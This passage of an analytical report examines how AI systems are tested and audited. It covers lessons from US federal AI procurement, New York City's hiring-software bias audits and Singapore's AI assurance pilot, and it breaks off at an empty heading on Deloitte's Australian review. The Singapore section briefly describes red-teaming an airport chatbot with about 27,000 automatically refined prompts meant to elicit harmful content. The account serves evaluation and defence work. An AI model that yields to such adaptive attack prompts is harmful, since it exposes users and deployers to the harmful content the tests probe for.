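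Some agencies are building AI skills. The State Department now teaches new foreign service officers how to use AI, which may help them spot errors but does not make them evaluators. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO plans to hire AI experts. They could find more bad purchases, but usually only after an agency has chosen its vendor. Such examples cannot establish whether the government as a whole has gained or lost evaluators since 2025, but they suggest that agencies already short of experts have fewer spare staff to fill the gap.

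### Why agencies did not record what they learned

OMB wants agencies to share what they learn about buying AI through an online repository run by GSA. None of the four agencies in GAO's review was systematically collecting lessons to put in it.

VA tried SoKat, software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, and dropped it in January 2023, before full use. Officials found that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. The evaluation worked, since VA compared the product with what it already had and stopped. But nobody documented the lessons, which could have helped with VA's several other AI purchases meant to prevent suicide.

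FEMA also learned that a model that assesses storm damage from aerial images struggled to tell different types of dwellings apart. Officials expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of what they had said. GAO found that FEMA had chosen to keep using the vendor for another 12 months, though DHS reported in February 2026 that it had retired the tool.

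Officials at all four agencies said they did not collect lessons because their policies did not require it. A more likely cause than lack of skill is that writing the record takes one team's time but benefits a later buyer, often in another office. The FEMA officials already knew about the dwellings and only had to write it down. GSA and Defense already had documents that praised sharing lessons, but praise alone had not changed what their staff did.

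GAO recommended that each agency make collection mandatory, and all four agreed. DHS planned to update its purchasing guide by July 2026. A requirement should produce more records, but an entry as general as "test early" won't help a buyer much. For the damage model, a useful entry would give the version, the region and the error rate for each type of dwelling.

### Whether pooling would help

Pooling looks most promising for products that many agencies use in the same way. GSA runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to chatbots from several companies, and tests the performance of the leading models. The results help GSA decide whether a new version is worth a higher price. Other agencies that want the same chatbot for office work could reuse those results, though each would still need to test its own applications.

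Test results are harder to reuse when the setting changes. Suppose one FEMA office finds that a model that assesses damage from images is right for 285 of 300 houses and 10 of 20 mobile homes, or 92% overall. In a county where half the dwellings are mobile homes, the same error rates would give an accuracy of only about 73%. A second office could recalculate the accuracy for its own county if it received the separate figures, but the overall figure alone would mislead it. Pooling results from several offices would make the figure for mobile homes more reliable, but the second office would still need some local images if the houses in its region look different.

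A system's purpose can change too. The critic from the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that one part of DHS may reuse a model that another part tested for a different mission, with different effects on privacy and civil rights. Under M-25-21, a major change of context or purpose counts as a significant modification, one that can make earlier evaluations misleading.

Agencies can also share contract terms. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) describes a standard AI clause that GSA made mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026. Officials in GAO's review had asked for vetted language of this kind, which could spare small agencies from negotiating alone. But any flaw in the wording of a shared clause is repeated in every contract that uses it. The GSA clause reserves the government's right to evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that the Electronic Frontier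 Foundation's legal director finds unclear. A tester would first have to decide what counts as a failure.

Sharing the experts themselves would probably help most with writing evaluation factors, the step where VA struggled. An agency may need someone for only a few weeks, too little to justify a permanent job, but a central team could do this work for one agency after another. VA's claims staff would still have to supply the old cases and the right answers. The team would also need enough people to avoid adding another delay. At the Library of Congress, staff propose more AI experiments than its support team can handle, and VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary contract can already take two years to award.

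## New York City's required audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 forbids employers in New York City to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Because the law requires many organizations to have their software tested at the same time, it offers some evidence on whether they lack skilled testers or lack a reason to hire them.

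### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or sort job applicants, or employees up for promotion. The city's rules (*NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, in AGORA's online collection of AI laws) apply only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

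An employer needs an audit even if the tool only decides whom to interview, but not for software that transcribes interviews. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official list of questions and answers, also exempts searches for people who have not yet applied. The requirement covers jobs located at least part-time at an office in the city and remote jobs attached to such an office. Employment agencies in the city must also comply.

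Suppose the insurer opens an office in Manhattan and grades applicants for claims jobs by an AI score for the résumé (30%), a recruiter's rating (35%) and a writing test (35%). The AI score has the lowest weight, so the insurer doesn't need an audit. But if the recruiter gives almost everyone four out of five and most applicants do equally well on the writing test, the AI score still largely determines who gets an interview. The insurer itself judges whether it needs an audit, just as federal agencies judge whether their own AI is high-impact and has to be tested.

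The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for ensuring the audit takes place. But a vendor can hire an auditor and share the results with its customers, so one audit can serve many employers. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The client still chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that large accounting firms have.

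DCWP does not approve auditors, and the rules do not require them to have any training or experience. One commenter in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* objected that the city was regulating companies that use AI but not their auditors, whereas auditors in finance have their own rules.

Before using the tool, the employer must publish the date of the latest audit, the source of its data, the results for each group and the date the employer starts using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice and explain how to request a different selection process, though the rules don't require it to offer one.

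### How the audit measures bias

The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

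Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This *four-fifths rule* is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool unless doing so violates a separate anti-discrimination law.

The rules also don't require the auditor to report how uncertain the ratio is. For the 50 men and 40 women above, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the result is compatible with anything from a large disadvantage for women to a small advantage.

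Many tools give applicants a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the insurer, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the insurer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate. Holistic AI, which became one of the busiest auditors under the law, warned DCWP in January 2023 that scores clustered around two separate values could make this measure misleading.

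### What pooled data can hide

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the tool produces opposite results at two of them:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.67 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled audit would show an impact ratio of 1.0 for both sexes, even though the ratio is 0.6 for women at A and for men at B. Gaps that large would rarely arise by chance with 200 applicants. B's preference for women does not help a woman whom A rejects.

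Pooling can also create a gap between men and women that doesn't exist at any single employer. Suppose employer C passes 60% of men and 60% of women, and employer D passes 20% of each. If 80 men and 20 women apply to C, and 20 men and 80 women apply to D, the pooled rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. The impact ratio for women is then 0.54, although each employer passes men and women at the same rate.

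The rules let an employer rely on other employers' data if it has never used the tool before, or if it gave the auditor the data from its own use. The second condition is a weak safeguard, because the rules set no minimum share for the employer's own data and don't require separate results for each employer. If an employer's 200 applicants make up 1% of the pool, they will barely affect the impact ratio. The employers don't need to be hiring for the same kind of job either, so an audit based mostly on supermarket cashiers could cover an insurer's claims handlers.

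A small employer has a good reason to pool its data with other employers, because it has too few applicants for a reliable ratio. Large employers don't have this problem. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told DCWP that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year. That is enough to calculate useful ratios of its own for most groups.

An employer may also use *test data*, meaning data that don't come from real use of the tool, if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant" or set requirements for test data. Statisticians use the term for results, such as a difference between two groups, so an auditor has to guess what it means for a whole audit.

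### What the audit leaves untested

The audit does not check whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would get impact ratios near 1.0 if enough people applied, even though it would be useless to the employer. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination.

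The insurer could answer that question by comparing applicants' scores with their later work, for example by counting how many of their claims decisions colleagues had to correct. But it would never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, whereas a hospital can find out whether a patient its model rated as low-risk developed sepsis.

The law also limits the audit to sex, race and ethnicity. It leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, partly because of industry lobbying, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. The audit examines one tool at a time, although an applicant may have to get past several tools and a recruiter.

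The audit also does not compare the software with the people it replaces. Another commenter told DCWP that recruiters often decide after ten seconds with a résumé, and that nobody can audit those decisions. The objection is reasonable, because a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 would improve on recruiters whose ratio was 0.6, and an employer that gave up the tool to avoid an audit might go back to those recruiters.

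### What researchers found in the published audits

Few employers seem to have published audits. An early search by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarize, found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no hiring software or has decided that its software isn't covered.

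Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, in a larger study presented in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The search took hundreds of hours because DCWP keeps no public collection. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies break it.

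Eleven auditors produced the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each wrote 20% of them, and BABL AI wrote 16%. Three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, 16% used test data, and the rest did not clearly state the source. Some of the test data could not have revealed bias. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which tends to give every group similar results no matter how the real tool behaves.

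In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The earlier study's 13 reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. Although 96% of those ratios were above 0.8, the other 4% averaged more than one low ratio per report.

Missing information makes even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, more applicants had missing information than had complete information. The auditor has to leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much they could matter by assuming that all of them belonged to one group. If s of a group's n known applicants were selected and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

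s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The tool that advanced 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men might also have had 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of the 50 advanced. Compared with the men's 50%, that gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. With this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. DCWP does not let auditors fill the gaps by guessing race or sex from other information, such as names.

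Other problems were plain mistakes or omissions. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it cannot be above 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate. Some audits printed selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants beside them. The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it.

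Gerchick and colleagues also found the same figures in different employers' reports. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, a hiring software company, that seemed to draw on the same analyses. This may be legal, since the rules allow employers to pool data, but an applicant to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

Some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic information for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

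Auditors have also criticized the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe problems with its data requirements, the groups it covers and the impact ratio itself. Their firm, Eticas, built software to automate the audits, which suggests that the calculations are not very hard. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point to decisions that require more judgment and that the rules largely leave to auditors: how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

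### How the city looked for violations

The New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025 as Report 2024-N-6. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

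DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the audits' quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the law-firm and industry accounts agree on the numbers.

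DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it. It also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which could have supplied technical expertise. The city had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had already published an audit, so reviewing them could not reveal an employer that had ignored the law altogether.

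DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received two in two years. The state's auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. Three-quarters of their calls did not reach DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

Better routing would solve only part of the problem. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but a rejected applicant may not know that a tool was involved unless the employer sent the required notice. An employer that ignores the whole law is less likely to attract a complaint than one that sends the notice but forgets to publish its audit, so the small number of complaints is not evidence that employers comply.

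DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to use the technology office's experts, check whether employers renew their audits every year and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible violations the state had found.

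### What has changed in 2026

DCWP now has more money, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more investigations and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the AI strategy Levine set out in a speech this fall emphasizes enforcing existing laws.

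The department has also gained data analysts. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* describes a new research division that helped recover $131.5 million for food delivery workers. The division's stated focus is wages and working hours, but analysts who can work out what a delivery company owed its workers could also calculate selection rates from an employer's applicant records.

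There is little public sign so far that any of this has affected Local Law 144. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists no fines, new rules or collection of audits, and still gives July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin". Investigations can take many months, so the new leadership may have cases it has not announced.

### What better testers could have fixed

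The law requires very little testing skill from employers. The insurer could comply by getting an audit from its vendor, adding its own applicants' data to the pool and posting the summary. It would need someone who knew statistics only if it wanted to know how its own applicants fared. An analyst who already had the applicants' sex, race and results could calculate that in a spreadsheet.

Employers have reasons not to audit their hiring software. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and the law firm DLA Piper suggests having lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings out of court. Skipping the audit may also be cheaper. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for a year. If an audit costs $20,000 and an employer without one has a 1% chance of paying the full year's fine, the expected fine is only about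 $5,500.

More skill would have helped some auditors. A competent reviewer would have noticed selection rates that didn't match the numbers beside them, and would not have used random scores as evidence about a real tool. But even an expert statistician who followed the rules on pooling and medians exactly could still publish a misleading ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also cite interviews that found auditors struggling to get the data they needed, which training cannot solve.

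A shortage of auditors does not seem to have limited the law's effect either. Eleven auditors produced 44 published reports over about 16 months, which suggests they could have taken on more work. But this is little evidence of how many people could run a harder test, such as checking whether a tool predicts job performance, because the law never created demand for one.

It is harder to tell how far a lack of skill explains the regulator's failures. Missing 16 of 17 possible violations suggests that DCWP's reviewers did not know what a sound audit looks like. But the department had written instructions and access to technical experts, and it used neither. Hiring a statistician would not have helped much unless managers had the statistician review the audits, and even a perfect review of published audits would have missed the employers that published nothing.

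Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator, DCWP, before they use a tool. A clerk with no statistical training could then see which registered tools had no current audit. Employers could still avoid registering by deciding that the law doesn't cover their tool, so the city would also need to make them declare any tool they consider exempt and explain why. DCWP's analysts could then ask a sample of employers for their raw data and calculate the impact ratio at the cut-off each employer actually uses.

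## Singapore's trial pairing companies with outside testers

Companies and outside testers in a Singapore trial had to work out for themselves what to test, whereas New York's law specifies which ratio auditors must calculate. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy, organized the trial with its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. IMDA (2025) announced the trial, called the Global AI Assurance Pilot, at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and testing ran from March to May.

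The AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot covers 17 organizations with generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organizations were in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other places, including the United States, Germany and Taiwan. Some pairs formed on their own, and the foundation matched the others. Each application had to use a large language model and be live or on its way to launch. An outside tester had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model, and couldn't merely review policies and paperwork.

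Five of the 17 "deployers" were developers planning to sell their applications to other businesses. Their pairings show how to test a product, but not whether the eventual customers could test it themselves.

Each organization listed the risks that worried it most and chose a subset to test within the schedule, which left some high-priority risks untested. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, followed by harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the use case.

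The organizers did not ask for the test results, and the pairs kept them confidential. The public record therefore covers how the pairs tested and roughly how long it took, but includes very little about how often the applications failed or whether anyone fixed them.

### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the pairing of Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital, with SoftServe, a digital consultancy. The hospital's application uses a version of Claude to read colonoscopy and tissue reports. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital worried about incorrect facts and advice that departed from the guidelines, especially because it hoped to use the application without a person checking every summary.

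Before the pilot, the hospital had graded summaries with an off-the-shelf quality score. Such a score may weight every claim equally, although one wrong polyp count can make a whole summary useless. SoftServe instead tested the facts and the recommendation separately, using scripts that didn't need an LLM judge. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymized past reports with correct answers set by its experts, and changed its prompt so that the application listed the eight facts in a fixed format. The scripts compared the facts and the recommendation with the experts' answers. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into code, so that a script could check whether the recommendation followed from the facts the AI had extracted.

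The pair reported that extracting one fact at a time appeared to be significantly more accurate than asking for all eight at once, though the comparison is loose because the one-at-a-time method seems to have helped produce the reference answers. They also found that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose the rules call for an early repeat examination if a patient has either one large polyp or many small ones. If the AI miscounts the small polyps of a patient who also has a large one, the advice is still correct. The same mistake could lead to the wrong advice for a patient without a large polyp, and a test of recommendations alone would have missed it.

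The test itself had faults. SoftServe's rules left out some unusual cases, and the pair did not run a planned check for contradictions in the experts' answers. The case study suggests that the application should quote the passage behind each fact so that a reviewer can check it quickly, but doesn't report whether the hospital made that change.

SoftServe thought 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones and suggested about 1,000. If the application were right on 95 of 100 reports, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 89% to 98%. With 950 of 1,000, it would narrow to between 93% and 96%, but the hospital's doctors would have to label ten times as many reports.

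### A bank's emails to wealthy clients

Standard Chartered, an international bank, was paired with PwC to test a tool that drafts emails for the managers who look after the bank's wealthy clients. The tool combines a client's data, an algorithm's investment recommendations and the bank's view of the markets, and the manager reviews the draft. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), the bank mainly wanted to avoid inaccurate emails and breaches of its internal rules, such as language that promises returns.

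The bank supplied 20 invented client profiles with two draft emails for each, and the bank and PwC then created more, including unusual cases. PwC used an LLM judge to find statements that contradicted the client data or had no basis in it. It also turned the tool's system prompt into a checklist and had the judge calculate the percentage of requirements each draft met. To measure consistency, PwC compared several drafts the tool wrote from the same data. To check the judge, human experts graded some of the drafts on the same measures.

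This design can miss some problems. A checklist taken from the system prompt shows whether the tool obeys the bank's instructions, but not whether the bank forgot to include a rule. A draft that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 95%, even if the one it breaks is the ban on promising returns. A tool that makes the same mistake in every draft would look perfectly consistent.

The bank and PwC kept their findings confidential, and the case study does not describe any changes to the tool. It reports that internal risk reviews and contracting took considerable time before testing could start.

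### An airport chatbot with two testers

AskMax, the chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, answers travelers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms tested it for different risks. PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, sent the chatbot about 27,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful content in six categories, such as illegal activities and hate. Its software refined the prompts based on the chatbot's answers. An LLM judge scored each answer from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

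PRISM Eval reported how many steps its software needed, on average, to get a harmful answer. But there is no accepted standard for how many steps are enough, so the airport had to judge the figure by its own expectations. PRISM Eval did not check factual accuracy, so even 27,000 prompts would not have revealed whether AskMax sent travelers to the wrong terminal.

Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, did check for factual errors. It simulated about 100 conversations with ordinary customers on each topic, using the airport's documents. One automated judge split each reply into separate claims and checked whether the documents supported each one. Others flagged toxic language and refusals to answer when the chatbot had enough information. The judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment to match the criteria agreed with the airport. Partway through, the testers noticed recurring patterns and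 changed their priorities, though the case study doesn't describe the patterns.

### How much work stayed with the deployer

Many pairings took 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Some of the case studies divide the hours between the two sides:

| Application | Deployer's or builder's hours | Tester's hours | Deployer's or builder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
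| Standard Chartered's emails | 100 | 520 | 16% |
| Tookitaki's money-laundering assistant | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| Changi Airport's chatbot (PRISM Eval's tests only) | 50, plus about a week from the chatbot's developer | 50 | About 64%, if the week was 40 hours |
| Changi General Hospital's summaries | About 30 for both sides together | | Not reported |

The bank's staff mostly created data, set up test scenarios and ran the tool. PwC planned the tests, wrote the software and the judge's instructions, and analyzed the results. PwC also provided expert review of the emails, so a deployer can buy some subject knowledge. But PwC could not decide what the bank may promise a client in an email. At the airport, the developer spent its week connecting the chatbot to PRISM Eval's system, which is ordinary software work.

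The published hours don't separate subject experts from IT staff and managers, so they don't show exactly how much expert time each test needed. The AI Verify Foundation found that organizations underestimate the demands on their experts, who help choose the risks, set the right answers, check the automated judges and interpret the results. Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, another tester, says on the foundation's web page for the program, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, that running tests is easy compared with "knowing what tests to execute and how to interpret the results".

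An outside firm can therefore sell attack prompts, grading software and statistical analysis, and spread their cost over many clients. The insurer with the claims chatbot could hire such a firm to grade thousands of conversations, but the insurer would still have to decide which answers are right and what error rate is acceptable.

### Lessons about designing the tests

The pairs used two methods to choose which risks to test. Standard Chartered and PwC started with a long list from the bank's risk framework and narrowed it down. Changi Airport started with what could most harm its users and reputation. The second approach is faster, but a company may have to justify its choices later, particularly to a regulator.

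Finding or creating realistic test data was the most common difficulty, named in 13 of the 17 cases. Even the hospital, which had old records, needed experts to label them. Tookitaki, which sells anti-money-laundering software to banks, had no client data to share. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes how Tookitaki's tester, Resaro, built 400 artificial alerts about suspicious customers. Half were ordinary English cases, 100 were in Mandarin, and 100 contained deliberate errors such as negative ages. Resaro knew the facts in each alert, so it could count how many the AI assistant's summary got right and how many it left out. But a bank's real records may contain different errors, so a bank that buys the assistant still needs to test it on its own data.

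AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) covers a public health chatbot run by Singapore's health technology agency. The tester AIDX found that artificial attack prompts often didn't resemble what people actually type.

Testers also need enough cases to find rare failures. To have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 0.01%, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts. In a guest essay in the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, writes that about 10,000 are enough, but that many would give only about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases, so they had little chance of seeing failures this rare.

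Testing inside an application can reveal where an error starts, as it did when SoftServe checked the extracted facts. It can also help testers refine their attacks, as it did when Advai used its knowledge of how Checkmate, a fact-checking service, passed work from one step to the next. This kind of testing requires the application to record its intermediate steps, and in four cases the lack of such records hindered the testing.

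The pairs also found that a standard measure can be defined in ways that differ importantly. A "faithfulness" score may count only statements that the source documents support, or any statement they don't contradict. If the insurer's chatbot told a customer that flood claims usually take ten days, and the policy didn't cover timing, the answer would fail under the first definition and pass under the second.

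AIDX warned that even an average score of 4.9 out of 5 could hide critical risks. It scored the health chatbot's answers from 1, for fully complying with a dangerous request, to 5, for refusing and redirecting the user. If 488 of 500 answers scored 5 and the other 12 scored 1, the average would be 4.9, but the chatbot would have fully complied with 12 dangerous requests.

LLM judges graded outputs in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the report's text and table disagree), and most testers compared the judges' grades with human ones. The choice of answers for human review matters as much as the number. In AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025), on a chatbot for Malaysian public agencies and utilities, experts reviewed only high-risk answers with low scores. If the judge wrongly gave a religiously offensive answer a high score, no expert would see it. In the airport case,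 Guardrails AI's reviewers checked a sample from every topic, which gave them a chance to catch such mistakes.

### What the testers may have missed

Nobody independently measured how many faults the testers missed. Two testers examined the airport's chatbot, but they looked for mostly different problems, so their results can't be used to check each other.

If two firms tested the same application for the same risks, the overlap between their findings would give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. If they worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the total would be about 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they found 16, so they missed about 4. The true number missed would probably be higher, because a fault that is hard for one tester to find is usually hard for the other too. The organizers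 could also plant known faults in a copy of an application and count how many a tester finds.

The participants volunteered, so they were probably more willing to test than most companies. They had only a few weeks, so the pilot could not show whether deployers keep testing after an update. The organizers wanted a market for AI assurance to grow, which gave them a reason to present outside testing favorably. But they reported the difficulties fairly openly, and their claim that deployers' own experts remain essential doesn't help sell outside testing.

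### The starter kit and the sandbox

In May 2025, IMDA released a draft testing guide based partly on the pilot. The first full version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), followed in January after feedback from more than 60 companies. It covers made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and malicious prompts. Under the guide, deployers test the application's outputs first, then its components, such as document search and filters, particularly if the outputs are poor.

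The guide is voluntary and sets no universal pass mark. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some common situations, but not for data leaks or biased decisions, which depend too much on the application. The guide gives deployers without testing experience a method, but they still have to supply the data and choose the pass mark.

In July 2025, the organizers turned the pilot into a continuing program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Despite its name, the program provides introductions and guidance but no software environment for the tests. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), an overview for applicants, results stay confidential, regulators can observe only if the participants agree, and tested applications receive no certificate. Testers may charge a fee, and the organizers planned to pay part of it in some cases, with testing in Singapore as one of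 the criteria. Pairs now have three months to finish the tests and write a case study.

By May 2026, the program had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, because the recap lists 13 new pairings. The newly tested applications include a job-matching tool, an accounting application with AI agents and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Changi General Hospital returned with a different tester, Guardrails AI, to check a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses. Its return suggests it found the first test useful, although that test's results remain secret.

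The new case studies also contain more about methods than about failure rates. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, on a tool that answers questions about Singapore law, reports that small changes in the wording of a question can change the right answer. Resaro also found that it had to check citations and completeness as well as correctness, because a lawyer could otherwise receive an accurate answer that cites the wrong case.

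Thirteen new pairings in about ten months is not many for a program that finds the tester and offers publicity. Few companies may want outside tests, but the organizers also turn away applications that would teach them nothing new. The pairings don't show what companies would pay either, since some testers worked for free in the pilot.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes specialized testing services as in "nascent supply" and reports that businesses struggle to choose a qualified firm. Yet the pilot quickly found 16 firms for 17 applications, so telling good testers from bad ones may be harder than finding them. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). A shared method would make two testers' results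 easier to compare.

The AI Verify Foundation has since launched the accreditation program and announced a first group of accredited firms. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation checks a firm's finances, capacity and technical skill in specific kinds of tests, using guidelines such as the starter kit to assess technical skill. Accreditation doesn't guarantee that an application the firm has tested is safe. A more direct test of skill would be to give each firm an application with planted faults and see whether it finds them.

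## Accountancy and consulting firms as AI assurers

Organizations that want outside help with testing can also turn to the large accounting and consulting firms, which many organizations already pay for audits or advice. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the Big Four accounting firms, to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte charged about A$440,000. Its final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist and included a quotation that does not appear in the court order cited as its source.

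### What the department bought

Australians on unemployment payments must complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, someone who misses a task without a valid reason can get a demerit and have their payment suspended. After five demerits in six months, they can lose one week's payment for the next failure, then two weeks' payment, and then have the payment cancelled. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the shorter of the two documents DEWR bought, reports that about 641,000 people a month were subject to these requirements in late 2024. About 195,000 had a payment suspended during the quarter.

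The system applies programmer-written rules to reports that employment service providers enter. Unlike a modern AI model, it was not trained on data. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether Deloitte could test the insurer's claims chatbot. It is better evidence of how a purchased review can go wrong and whether the buyer can notice.

The title "Statement of Assurance" suggests more than the contract provided. In accounting, an assurance engagement follows professional standards and ends in a formal conclusion on whether something meets set criteria. The statement's page of limitations describes Deloitte's services as "advisory in nature" and expresses no opinion under the Australian assurance standards. It also excludes legal advice, although one of the review's tasks was to assess whether the system delivered the framework consistently with social security law. A buyer who had never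 commissioned assurance could easily mistake this advisory work for it.

### Which checks failed

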